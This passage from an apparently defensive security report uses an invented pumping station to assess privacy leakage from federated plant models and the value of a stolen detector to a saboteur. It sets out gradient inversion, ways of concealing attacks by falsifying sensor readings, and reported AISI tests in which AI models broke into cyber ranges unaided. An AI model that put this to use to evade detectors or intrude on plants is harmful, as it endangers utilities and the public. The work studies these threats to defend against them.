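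The user-level results are based on few cases. "No false positives" means none among 20 outsiders in each run, and a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of outsiders would still flag none of 20 about 36 per cent of the time. The scores also varied widely between runs. An operator would need about 300 outside sites with no false positives to show that a site-level test has a false-positive rate below 1 per cent, and few vendors have that many sites.

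### What a positive result proves

The false-positive rate matters so much because most sites an attacker might suspect were not in the training data. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1-in-50 chance that Tarnwick contributed to a vendor's model, then gets a positive result from a test with a true-positive rate of 10 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

In 50,000 such cases, the suspected station would be in the training data 1,000 times. The test would correctly flag 100 of those and wrongly flag 49 of the other 49,000. Since 100 of the 149 flags would be correct, a flag raises the probability that Tarnwick contributed from 2 per cent to about 67 per cent. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, there would be 490 wrong flags and the probability would be only 17 per cent.

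A negative result would lower the attacker's estimate of the probability of membership only from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent, because the test misses 900 of the 1,000 true members. A leakage report should give the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, because an average over all thresholds can look harmless even when an attacker can easily identify a few sites with confidence.

### How federated updates expose readings

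In federated learning, the simplest update a site can send to the central server is a gradient, a list of numbers, one for each parameter, showing how the model's error would change if that parameter increased slightly. Because the site calculates the gradient from its readings, the server can sometimes reconstruct those readings from the gradient.

Suppose a shared model predicts Tarnwick's next scaled flow reading from its current tank level, using forecast = 0.5 × level + 0.2. The level is 0.60, so the forecast is 0.50, but the actual flow is 0.90. For squared error, the gradient for the constant is 2 × (0.50 − 0.90) = −0.80, and the gradient for the weight is that number times the level, or −0.48. The server receives only −0.80 and −0.48. Dividing the second by the first gives the level, 0.60. The server already has the model, so it can calculate the forecast and then the actual flow,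 0.50 + 0.80/2 = 0.90.

If Tarnwick averaged the gradients of two records before sending them, the server would have only two numbers from which to find four readings, so this calculation would fail. But a real network has thousands of parameters, so its gradient contains much more information. In gradient inversion, an attacker can start with invented readings, calculate the gradient they would produce, and adjust the readings until that gradient matches the one the site sent.

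In *TS-Inverse*, Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025) adapted gradient inversion to forecasting. Their attack also favours readings that repeat regularly and follow a steady trend, and it trains a separate model on similar data to estimate the range the readings should fall in. They tested it on three electricity datasets, including the Portuguese data, and on outdoor air-quality measurements.

The experiments assumed a server that follows the rules but studies everything it receives. It sees each site's own gradient, calculated from a single small batch of training examples, and knows the model's design, the batch size and the sequence length. It also has data similar to the site's. This data came from a separate part of the same dataset, which is a generous assumption for an outsider but less so for a vendor with other customers in the same industry.

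The researchers measured errors on a scale from 0 to 2, where 0.1 means a rebuilt reading is off by roughly a tenth. With one example per batch and a simple, fully connected network, errors were below 0.0001 on all four datasets. Readings were harder to rebuild from a convolutional network designed for sequences, with some connections randomly switched off during training. Errors on past readings ranged from 0.09 for the Portuguese data to 0.51 for air quality, but the attack still recovered almost exactly the values the network was being trained to predict.

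Larger batches also made the attack harder. With four examples from the Portuguese data, the error on past readings was 0.52 for the convolutional network, and assuming a repeating pattern reduced it to 0.16. The best strength for this assumption differed between datasets, and a real attacker would not have the true readings needed to choose it. The results cover batches of one to four, whereas Johansson and colleagues trained their forecasters on batches of 1,024. The attack also assumes that a site sends an update after every batch. Training on many batches before sending an update would mix their effects, which should make the site's readings harder to recover.

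Recurrent networks mostly prevented detailed reconstruction, although the attack could still extract the general trend. A version with a fully connected output layer still exposed the values to be forecast. Meijer and colleagues also tried simple defences on the fully connected network. Removing part of the gradient hardly helped. Adding random noise raised their own attack's error on past readings to 0.59, but an older attack trained on noisy gradients had an error of only 0.22. Engineers who test a defence should therefore include an attack trained against it.

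### An audit at the aggregation server

Ordinary network diagrams can hide this risk. Imperatrice and Romano (2026) point out in *Toward Realistic Privacy Risk in FL-Enabled OT Intrusion Detection Systems* that the Purdue model doesn't account for model updates. In their design, devices at Level 1 train local models and send updates up through the supervisory levels to a server in the buffer network between the plant and the business. Firewalls can detect the exchange but not what process information the updates contain. Encrypting the connection keeps outsiders from reading the updates, but the server still has to decrypt them.

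Imperatrice and Romano propose adding a view of the network, the "ML Plane", that shows where updates travel and who can read them. They would also place an auditing program on the aggregation server. The program would capture each site's update before the server averages it with the others, run a membership test on it, and compare the results with the actual training data.

The audit design is a proposal, and the researchers had not yet run the leakage experiments when the paper appeared. They were building a simulated smart grid that would use household energy profiles and wind farm operating data. Their plan addresses a real gap, but the auditor would collect both the true data and the updates that an attacker wants. An operator who adopted the plan would need to protect the auditor at least as well as the server.

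The choice of sites matters in such tests. *On the Tradeoffs of On-Device Generative Models in Federated Predictive Maintenance Systems* (2026) divides the SWaT testbed's data into five consecutive periods and treats each as a separate participant. This is reasonable for studying training, but a membership test on those participants would distinguish between periods at one plant rather than between plants.

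### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the sites' updates without seeing any individual update. Each pair of sites agrees on a random number, which one site adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose Tarnwick and two other stations, Elmsby and Oxcombe, want to send the updates 4, 7 and 1.

| Site | Update | Shared with Tarnwick | Shared with Elmsby | Shared with Oxcombe | Number sent |
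|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnwick | 4 | – | +30 | +12 | 46 |
| Elmsby | 7 | −30 | – | +25 | 2 |
| Oxcombe | 1 | −12 | −25 | – | −36 |

The server adds 46, 2 and −36 to get 12, the same total as 4, 7 and 1, because the random numbers cancel out. Real systems use much larger random numbers and need a way to recover the total if a site loses its connection halfway through.

This prevents the server from inverting Tarnwick's gradient, but the total can still leak information. If Elmsby and Oxcombe shared their updates with the server, it could subtract them from the total of 12 to find Tarnwick's. In a group of two, each site can subtract its own update from the total to find the other's. Secure aggregation doesn't change the finished model, so anyone who can query it can still run a membership test.

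Imperatrice and Romano consider it computationally demanding for many OT devices, and their auditor would not work with it because the auditor has to read individual updates. An operator may therefore have to choose between hiding the updates from the server and inspecting them there.

### Differential privacy and the limit it sets

Differential privacy limits leakage from the finished model as well. It requires that a model come out much the same whether or not one protected unit, such as a single reading, was in the training data. Suppose D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one such unit. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible outcomes O,

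Pr[M(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in O] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit. The usual training method keeps any one example from having too much influence by scaling down its gradient if the gradient exceeds a maximum length. It then adds random noise before updating the model.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let O be all the models that would make the attacker answer "member". If the unit was in the training data, the probability of that answer is the true-positive rate (TPR), and if it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Substituting them gives

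TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the true-positive rate is at most 2.7 per cent. This limit holds for any attack, including future ones. The next table also shows how high a positive result could raise the attacker's 1-in-50 suspicion.

| ε (with δ = 0) | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest probability after a positive test |
|---|---|---|
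| 0.1 | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 20% | 29% |
| 5 | No limit from this formula | 75% |

Engineers can also use the bound to check a vendor's claimed ε. If a test has a true positive rate of 10 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 100, which requires ε to be at least 4.6 when δ = 0. If a reliable audit produced that result for a vendor claiming ε = 1, the vendor's training or calculations would contain an error. A weak result would not prove the claim, as with an extraction audit.

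### Why protecting readings does not protect a plant

In differential privacy, a value of ε means little unless we know how much data it protects. In *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting*, Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues (2025) distinguish protecting a short run of readings from protecting everything one person contributed. In their example, hospitals record how many patients they have each day. Protecting any 14 consecutive days would hide one two-week stay, but not several short stays spread over the year.

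Forecasting makes even a single reading harder to protect, because each reading appears in many training examples. If each example covers 120 hours and starts one hour after the previous one, most readings appear in 120 examples. A vendor that protected each example as if it were unrelated to the others would underestimate the leakage. Schuchardt and colleagues derived privacy guarantees that account for this overlap.

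A plant contributes far more than one set of readings. With δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one set weakens to at most k × ε for k sets. If a vendor protected each set of Tarnwick's readings with ε = 0.01, a day's 96 sets would have an ε of 0.96, but a year's 35,040 sets would have an ε of about 350, which is so high that the guarantee is meaningless.

The same arithmetic applies when an operator protects and releases data day by day. *Differentially Private Synthetic Voltage Phasor Release for Distribution Grids* (2026), a paper on artificial data for electricity networks, adds up the daily ε values to get the total for a longer record. At an ε of 0.1 a day, the total for a year would be 36.5.

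Protecting individual readings therefore doesn't hide facts that run through all of them, such as the levels at which Tarnwick's pumps start and stop.

A vendor could treat each site as the protected unit by limiting the size of its whole update and then adding noise. This is hard with few sites. If no update can be longer than 1, replacing one site's update can move the average of five updates by up to 0.4, but the average of 1,000 by only 0.002. The group of five would need 200 times as much noise for the same protection.

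Whole-site protection would prevent a detector trained only on Tarnwick's data from learning how Tarnwick behaves, because the detector would have to come out much the same if another station's data replaced all of Tarnwick's. Differential privacy therefore suits a vendor's shared model better than a plant's own detector, which the operator has to protect mainly by controlling access.

### Measured costs in accuracy

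Johansson and colleagues measured how much this kind of noisy training worsened forecasts on the Portuguese electricity data. At their highest noise setting, the N-HiTS forecaster's average error rose by 19 per cent, while the best attack's true-positive rate for single records, at a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate, fell from 7.1 to 3.3 per cent. Limiting the gradients without adding noise lowered the true-positive rate to 5.7 per cent and raised the error by 3.5 per cent. They did not run the site-like test on these models, although it had revealed far more leakage before.

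Schuchardt and colleagues protected single readings in road-traffic data with ε = 1. Their best forecaster's error score, which also accounts for each forecast's uncertainty, rose 17 per cent, from 0.124 to 0.145. This was still well below the 0.251 scored by a simple forecast that repeated the previous season's pattern.

Differential privacy can reduce performance much more in detection. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.95 without it and 0.74 with ε = 1. Reaching 0.74 required adjusting the learning rate to the amount of noise, because the model almost completely failed with a fixed schedule.

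Noise can also delay alarms. In *PRECISE*, Yamana, Ramanan and colleagues (2025) studied utilities that send a regulator noisy summaries of their detectors' errors so that the regulator can check reported attacks. They added noise to the summaries, not to the training, and used data from two industrial control testbeds. On one testbed, HAI, the ordinary test detected the attack within 200 seconds in all 50 runs at each setting. The noisy test did so in only 16 to 26 per cent of runs, rising to 88 to 92 per cent by 600 seconds.

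The noisy test's false-alarm rate on HAI was about 8 per cent, which Yamana and colleagues describe as low. At Tarnwick, which takes 96 sets of readings a day, that rate would produce nearly eight false alarms daily. Some runs also used ε = 100 for part of the disclosure, a value at which the bound on membership inference rules out almost nothing. The detection results are therefore not good evidence of how much strong privacy would worsen detection.

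The closest experiment to shared training on plant equipment uses simulated pumps. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) describes a federated model that distinguishes healthy pumps from those with leaks, blocked inlets or worn bearings. Four sites each held 400 training samples. With ε = 0.01 in each of 150 training rounds, or about 0.12 in total, every private method performed poorly. With ε = 0.2 per round, or about 2.5 in total, the best private methods performed nearly as well as the model trained without privacy protection.

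In this design, the noise each site needs is inversely proportional to its number of samples. But the guarantee covers only one sample. Replacing all 400 of a site's samples could change its update by up to 400 times the limit for one sample, so hiding a whole site by the same method would take 400 times as much noise.

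## Judging how far a stolen model would help a saboteur

Differential privacy can't hide Tarnwick's behaviour from someone who has the station's own detector, so the engineers need to decide how closely to guard the file. That depends on what a saboteur could do with it. It might help them conceal a physical disturbance by falsifying reported readings so that a detector misses it. It might also help them plan a disturbance by predicting its effect on the plant.

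In both cases, the fair comparison is with a saboteur who has no stolen model but does have network access and recorded plant data. Nobody can falsify a reading or send a command remotely without access, and an intruder who has access can usually record data too. For concealment, the value of the theft is then

added value = recall against the best attack without the model − recall against the best attack with it.

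This can't be negative, because a thief can always ignore the model and use the recordings.

### Concealment with and without the detector

Erba and colleagues' 2020 study of water systems still helps estimate this gain because it tested both kinds of attacker on the same detectors. The white-box attacker could run a complete copy of the detector privately, while the black-box attacker had only recordings of normal operation. Both could falsify some of the messages between the PLCs and the SCADA system during a disturbance.

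The table gives the detector's recall in each case. WADI is the physical testbed and BATADAL the simulated town network.

| Readings the attacker could falsify | System | No concealment | Best attack without the model | Attack using the model | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One PLC's | WADI | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| One PLC's | BATADAL | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| All | WADI | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 |
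| All | BATADAL | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

The stolen detector helped the attacker in only one of the four cases. When an attacker controls every sensor the detector compares, it has little accurate data left to check the false readings against. If the attacker controls only one PLC, the other sensors' readings remain accurate and can be inconsistent with the false ones. On WADI, the stolen detector helped the attacker avoid those inconsistencies. It is unclear why it gave no advantage on BATADAL.

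All four cases assume that the attacker already controls sensor messages. A thief who copies Tarnwick's detector from an off-site backup can't conceal anything until they also reach the network. Erba and colleagues note that fully authenticated sensor signals would eventually prevent this kind of attack, although they would hinder normal operation somewhat.

In the one-PLC cases, the black-box attacker could falsify only a few sensors' messages but could read all of them. When the researchers let this attacker read only the one PLC's messages, recall was 0.45 on WADI and 0.39 on BATADAL. Replaying old readings, which needs no model, hid the attack slightly better on BATADAL, with a recall of 0.36. Erba and colleagues treat the white-box results as unchanged by this restriction, which would put the model's added value at 0.33 on WADI and 0.02 on BATADAL. These figures are probably too high,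 because a stolen detector needs current readings from all its sensors to calculate an error, and this attacker would have only some.

An attacker without the model does not need years of recordings either. Erba and colleagues repeated the black-box attack with 5 per cent of the normal data, again with all sensors under the attacker's control. The detector's recall was 0.22 on BATADAL, compared with 0.14 when the attacker had all the data. On WADI, where 5 per cent amounts to about 16 hours, recall was 0.24, compared with 0.31 with the full data. The attacker did better there with less data, so differences of this size may be due to chance in training. Even in 2020, a laptop could train the attacker's own model on the full data in 36 seconds for BATADAL and about eight minutes for WADI.

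The researchers also ran a live test on WADI, in which they caused five disturbances. The detector caught four of them without concealment and none with it, whether or not the attacker had the model. The test assumed that the attacker controlled all the sensors, and the researchers only simulated falsifying the readings. It therefore shows that the calculations are fast enough for a running plant, but not that an intruder could gain the access needed to use them.

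### What the recall figures leave out

Recall in this study is measured over individual moments rather than whole disturbances. WADI produces a set of readings every second, so a ten-minute disturbance contains 600 of them. At a recall of 0.12, the detector would flag 72 on average, and an operator might need only one alarm to start investigating. But the flagged moments may all belong to a few disturbances, leaving others undetected. A utility that repeats the test should therefore also count how many disturbances set off no alarm.

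The white-box results also depend on an exact copy of the detector, and Erba and colleagues did not test a surrogate. On WADI, a good surrogate would presumably reduce recall to between 0.12 and 0.36, but one that is unreliable near the alarm threshold could give the saboteur wrong results for the readings that matter most. An old model file has a similar weakness if the engineers have since recalibrated the detector.

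The results could also understate how much a stolen model helps. Erba and colleagues say that their attacks are not necessarily optimal, and they limited how long the white-box attacker could search, so a better method might find some advantage on BATADAL. The zeros in the table show only that the attacker gained nothing from using the model in this way.

### Detectors that resist false readings

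In *No Need to Know Physics* (December 2020), two of the same researchers, Erba and Tippenhauer, tested four detectors built on other principles. They assumed an attacker who had recordings but knew neither the detector's internals nor the physics of the plant. Three of the detectors failed, with recall falling from 0.63 to 0.06, from 0.47 to less than 0.001, and from 0.28 to zero. One of the three was the rule-based detector by Feng and colleagues, which the researchers had to rebuild from its description. They could not reproduce its original results on SWaT or WADI, so they tested it on BATADAL.

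The detectors accepted some false signals that were crude enough for a person to recognise. A stolen model would have given a saboteur almost no extra help against these three detectors, which were already failing without one.

The fourth detector, a support vector machine (a classifier that draws a boundary between normal and abnormal readings), held up much better. It looks at three sensors at two different times, so it can check whether readings agree with each other and with earlier ones. Its recall was 1.00 without falsification, 0.96 when the attacker used recordings to falsify one of the three sensors, 0.77 when they falsified two, and zero when they falsified all three.

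Erba and Tippenhauer then retrained the detector without some of its inputs. Every type of false signal they tried reduced its recall to zero when it could no longer compare sensors, and one type did so when it could no longer compare readings from different times. A version trained only on normal data stayed resilient, which is encouraging for plants with no recorded attacks to learn from. But the data came from a three-sensor simulation of SWaT, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to a plant with hundreds of sensors.

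The study did not test an attacker who had stolen the resilient detector. Earlier research describes attacks on this type of classifier, but they require either its internals or a surrogate, and the study left them out. A utility that replaces a weak detector with a resilient one may therefore make the model file more valuable to a thief, since recordings alone would no longer be enough for an attack.

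Adversarial training is another possible defence. Developers alter some examples to mislead a model, then train it to classify them correctly. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) generated 112,480 such examples from SWaT's attack data and combined them with 410,400 normal records. They trained three kinds of classifier on the mixture and reported 95 per cent accuracy on the attack dataset.

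This figure is less impressive than it seems, because 88 per cent of the test records were normal, and one of the three classifiers scored 88 per cent without ever raising an alarm. The best classifier detected 34,060 of the 53,900 attack records, or 63 per cent, with no false alarms. The test was also not fully independent, because the training examples were altered versions of records from the test dataset.

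Mustafa and colleagues did not test whether their classifiers could withstand concealment, so their study doesn't address the 2020 results. Erba and colleagues argue that adversarial training can't be applied to reconstruction-based detectors in any case, because these learn only from normal data. For now, the evidence better supports checking consistency across sensors and over time.

### Plant models as planning aids

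A planner needs a model that takes an action such as stopping a pump as input and predicts what will happen next. Tarnwick's autoencoder can't do this because its three inputs don't include the pumps. The town's demand forecaster predicts water use, not how the station will respond to a command.

*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) examines how machine learning could help attackers cause physical damage. Cary and Cebul wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a US policy research centre. Attackers who want a precise effect need a nearly complete understanding of the plant, which the industry calls process comprehension. Some past attackers spent up to seven months in a target's network before they acted. Two factories that make the same product may have very different control systems, so attackers have to repeat much of this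 work at each site.

Cary and Cebul's main evidence is an earlier experiment on a water treatment testbed. Its researchers trained models of the testbed on historian data, then used a search algorithm to look for settings that would make a simulated tank overflow. They found 27 different attacks, and further tests showed that these also worked on the testbed itself. The testbed lacked the offline mechanical protection that might have prevented damage at a working plant.

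Most important for an operator, those researchers did not need a stolen model, because the historian held enough data to build one. Cary and Cebul therefore recommend protecting the historian first. An intruder who already has its records would save time by stealing a finished model but gain little else.

A detailed engineering simulator could be worth much more to a saboteur. Cary and Cebul point out that makers of commercial plant simulators assume their users are legitimate and have access to all the relevant data, not just the historian's. Such a simulator may include pipe dimensions, equipment limits and conditions the plant has never experienced, which a thief could not reconstruct from a year of normal readings. An operator that owns a simulator should rate it separately from its detectors and forecasters, and probably higher.

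Cary and Cebul expected planning models to help only attackers who could already carry out industrial attacks, which in practice meant mostly states. These attackers could rehearse on their own computers and fail less often. Less skilled attackers would still have to steal the data, write code for unfamiliar industrial protocols and place it correctly. This judgement was reasonable in 2020, but it depended on such skills remaining rare.

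### Finding disruptive states in recorded attacks

A more recent study searched for disruptive states without a predictive model. In *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (August 2025), Umer, Ahmed and colleagues applied rule mining to SWaT's records and obtained 835,020 candidate patterns. They discarded 717,060 because these matched rules that also held in normal operation. They then found 3,026 of the remaining 117,960 patterns (2.6 per cent) in the plant's normal recordings from 2015.

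The researchers then chose 24 patterns at random and tried them on the running testbed. Nineteen had an effect, two had none that they could observe, and three described what the plant was already doing. Nineteen out of 24 is 79 per cent, but with so few trials the true share could plausibly be from 60 to 91 per cent.

The method found fewer distinct threats than the total suggests, since many patterns are variations on one another. An effect is also much less serious than damage. The researchers ended each trial within about seven minutes, partly to avoid a major fault. In some trials they first had to change the state of other equipment, because interlocks (built-in rules that block unsafe combinations) would otherwise have stopped them. They didn't compare their patterns with randomly chosen commands, some of which would presumably also disturb a plant, so the success rate doesn't show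 how much the mining contributed.

The study has limited relevance to model theft because Umer and colleagues mined its patterns from records of 36 attacks that experts had designed and carried out on the testbed. An ordinary utility has no such records. Tarnwick's historian contains data only from normal operation and a few faults, so a model trained on it can't supply examples of attacks.

### Between a prediction and physical damage

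Even a good plant model makes errors, and these accumulate when each prediction becomes the input for the next. Suppose a model of Tarnwick's tank overestimates the level by 1 centimetre at every fifteen-minute step. After 12 hours, or 48 steps, it would be 48 centimetres too high, about a fifth of the tank's normal range. If the errors were equally likely to be high or low, many would cancel out, leaving a typical total of about 7 centimetres. A saboteur can't tell which case applies without comparing the predictions with the real plant. The errors also tend to grow when they matter most, because a damaging disturbance takes the plant outside the conditions in the training data.

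Safety equipment is a separate obstacle. Some of it is mechanical, such as a relief valve that opens when pressure gets too high. A cyber attack cannot switch off a valve that has no network connection. Other safety systems are connected but hard to defeat. Cary and Cebul describe a 2016 attack in which the attackers blacked out part of Kyiv for several hours but failed to disable the grid's protective features.

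Attackers also make mistakes. In 2017, intruders tried to take control of the safety controllers at a Saudi oil and gas plant. According to Cary and Cebul, an error in the intruders' code put the safety system into its fail-safe state and shut the plant down without lasting damage. In 2014, an industrial plant reportedly discovered spying software because the software had accidentally set off an emergency shutdown. Knowing which readings a detector classifies as normal would not have helped any of these attackers.

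Finally, operators may notice that something is wrong and switch to manual control or send someone to the site. Tarnwick has nobody on the premises, so a visit would take time, but its operators could learn of a problem in ways other than through a detector, such as a phone call from a resident with no water.

These obstacles limit how much a stolen model helps a saboteur, as an invented example shows. Suppose a saboteur has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the control network, a 40 per cent chance of predicting the plant's response correctly, a 20 per cent chance of getting past the safety equipment and a 50 per cent chance of finishing before the operators step in. If these chances are independent, the overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2 per cent. A stolen model that doubled the chance of a correct prediction would raise the overall chance to 4 per cent. In practice the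 chances aren't independent, because someone who understands the process well may also be better at anticipating the safety equipment and the operators.

These obstacles matter mainly to a saboteur who wants a particular result. The German steel mill attack that Hanrahan and Lacy describe caused massive damage, possibly by accident. An intruder who wants to disrupt a plant, or doesn't care what breaks, needs much less process knowledge and so has less reason to steal a model.

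### How scarce process knowledge is in 2026

Industrial attacks have long been difficult partly because they require process knowledge. AI could make them easier by explaining equipment, interpreting unlabelled data or carrying out the network intrusion itself. The strongest recent evidence concerns intrusion.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke through AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*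 (Thesis9, 2026).

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as an enterprise network, so despite its name it does not simulate a power plant. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, identifies the network's fictional owner as a company doing sensitive commercial research. The models did not have to understand a physical process or get past a safety system. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public should find the same models less helpful.

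For Tarnwick, the result suggests that the utility's office network is easier to break into than it was a year ago. The vendor's repository, the backups and the assistant's document store may all be on similar networks. The result gives no direct evidence about what an AI model could do once it had access to the pumps.

AISI's older Cooling Tower range comes closer to that question because it focuses on operational technology (OT). An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI cautioned that this revealed little about the model's OT skills because it got stuck in the IT sections. A newer version became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. Both this range and its companion were small and undefended, and the model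 started with access to the network. A model can also complete a simulation without knowing how a particular real plant behaves.

These limits may not last, because models are improving quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and later models exceeded that trend. Safeguards on commercial models may not hold attackers back for long either. In 2025, models with downloadable weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks. AISI has since found smaller gaps, but it warns that these don't show whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

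*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* reports CISA's view that AI agents change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. If CISA is right, saboteurs still need the same information about a plant, but more of them may be able to get it.

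Some kinds of process knowledge are becoming less scarce faster than others. General knowledge, such as how a pump or a PLC works, was never secret, and a language model can now explain it to anyone. The skill to turn recordings into a working model is probably less scarce too, because training a small neural network is routine programming. That weakens Cary and Cebul's conclusion that only advanced attackers would benefit, although the AISI tests did not cover building or using a plant model.

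Facts specific to one plant are still scarce. General engineering knowledge is not enough for a language model to work out the level at which Tarnwick's pumps start. The intruders in Poland in 2025 used stolen operational information to plan their attack, which suggests that such facts are still worth stealing.

Better AI therefore makes a stolen model less valuable to an intruder who can reach the historian, since they can more easily build their own, but it may make the model more valuable to someone who has only the model, because AI can help them interpret it. That person must still get into the control network to act on what they learn, but AI is making that easier too. In the invented example, doubling the chance of reaching the network would raise the overall chance of damage as much as doubling the chance of a correct prediction.

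### A rating for Tarnwick

The engineers can now rate how much further each stolen item would help a saboteur who already has network access and several weeks of recordings. These ratings can differ from the inventory's, which cover how sensitive each item is on its own. The scaling ranges, for example, rate high in the inventory but lower here, because this saboteur can already see the pumps' start and stop levels in the recordings.

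| Stolen item | Help with concealment | Help with planning | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with scaling file and threshold | Low | Low | One PLC reports all three readings, so recordings would probably serve as well |
| Rule list and supplied plant map | Low to medium | Medium | They state control logic and connections that recordings reveal only in part |
| Demand forecaster | None | Low | Flow recordings already show the town's habits |
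| Schedule recommender | None | Low to medium | It contains the lowest permitted tank level, which the tank may never have reached |
| Assistant's document store | Low | High | It holds logic diagrams and safety shutdown limits that the historian lacks |

The autoencoder's rating for concealment is low because an intruder could deceive the detector without stealing it. Anyone who controls the PLC's messages controls everything the detector sees, as in the cases where Erba and colleagues' attackers did best without the model. Protecting the model file would not fix this. If the utility trained one detector on several stations together, an intruder at Tarnwick would control only part of its input. The detector would then be harder to deceive from recordings alone, and the engineers should raise the rating for stealing it to medium, in line with the one-PLC result on WADI.

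For a thief with no network access and no recordings, every concealment rating falls to "none". The autoencoder's planning rating rises to "medium" because its scaling file would reveal pump levels this thief could not otherwise see.

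## Securing model files, hardware and supplier contracts

A utility should give a trained model the same sensitivity rating as its training data, unless tests justify a lower one. If exporting Tarnwick's historian records requires a manager's approval, copying the detector should too. This rule is a cautious default rather than an established finding. CISA's joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), warns that plant data may persist statistically in a model. An audit that finds no leaks can't rule them out.

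Engineers who lower a rating should record the tests, the query budget and the model version, and the lower rating should lapse when the vendor retrains the model. If leakage tests on the demand forecaster revealed only what an outsider could guess from the size of the town, the engineers could reasonably lower its rating from medium to low. They couldn't reasonably lower the rating of the autoencoder's scaling file, and a list of mined rules should be rated higher than the raw data.

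### Adapting advice written for much larger models

The most detailed advice on protecting model files concerns the largest language models. The US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and described five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the last. Level 3 defends against criminal groups and insiders. Level 5 defends against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, but RAND did not think it was achievable at the time. The levels are based on expert judgement about AI companies, and nobody has measured how well they work at a plant.

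RAND assumes a model takes up terabytes, a size that makes copying easier to notice and prevent. Tarnwick's autoencoder might have 10,000 four-byte parameters, or 40 kilobytes in total. A thief with a connection of 100 megabits per second would need about 22 hours to copy one terabyte and 0.003 seconds to copy the autoencoder.

This undermines one of RAND's level 4 measures, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. For the theft of 40 kilobytes to take a day, the limit would have to be below four bits per second, which is too slow for an ordinary network link. But Tarnwick's detector only needs to send one 32-bit error value every fifteen minutes, or 3,072 bits a day. A gateway that passed only those values would take 104 days to leak the whole file. Such a gateway could work if nobody needed the same link for logs, screens or remote maintenance. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about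 rate limits even for large models.

Other RAND recommendations are easier to apply, including keeping all copies of the model on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and providing software that lets users run the model but not copy it. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, so a utility that relies on contractors should also adopt some level 3 measures, such as requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions.

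A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), may suit small industrial models better. It covers how AI companies can protect design know-how, which is compact enough to leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people and systems hold all of it. Tarnwick's pump levels are two numbers, which an engineer could memorise. The utility could therefore store the scaling file and threshold apart from the weights, under different accounts, and combine them only on the server that runs the detector.

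### Controls from collection to deletion

The utility should first reduce what there is to steal, because later controls cannot protect data that a vendor has already lost.

| Control | Theft route it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Collect less | Theft of facts that the model never needed | Theft of whatever it does need |
| Remove names and unneeded metadata | Reading the list of instruments from the file | Identifying instruments by how their readings behave |
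| Restrict and log access | Copying by former contractors and staff who don't need the file | Copying by authorised people, or with their passwords |
| Encrypt files | Reading a stolen laptop, disk or backup | Copying the model from memory as it runs; extraction |
| Protect keys | Decrypting a stolen file with a key stored beside it | Misuse by someone who controls the key |
| Control backups | Restoring a forgotten copy elsewhere | Copies held by the vendor or integrator |
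| Delete retired copies | Theft of an old version | Copies that a thief already has or the inventory omits |

Exporting less data can limit what a vendor learns. The demand forecaster needs past flow but not tank level. If the utility exports 8,760 hourly flow totals instead of 35,040 rows of all three readings, the tank levels at which the pumps start and stop never leave the plant. A vendor that wants more columns can first show, on a small sample, how much they improve the forecast.

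For the autoencoder, the utility can scale the readings itself before exporting them and withhold the scaling file from the vendor. The utility can also replace historian tags with codes, although Sheng and colleagues' work on unlabelled network traffic suggests that codes wouldn't stop someone who had other data from the plant.

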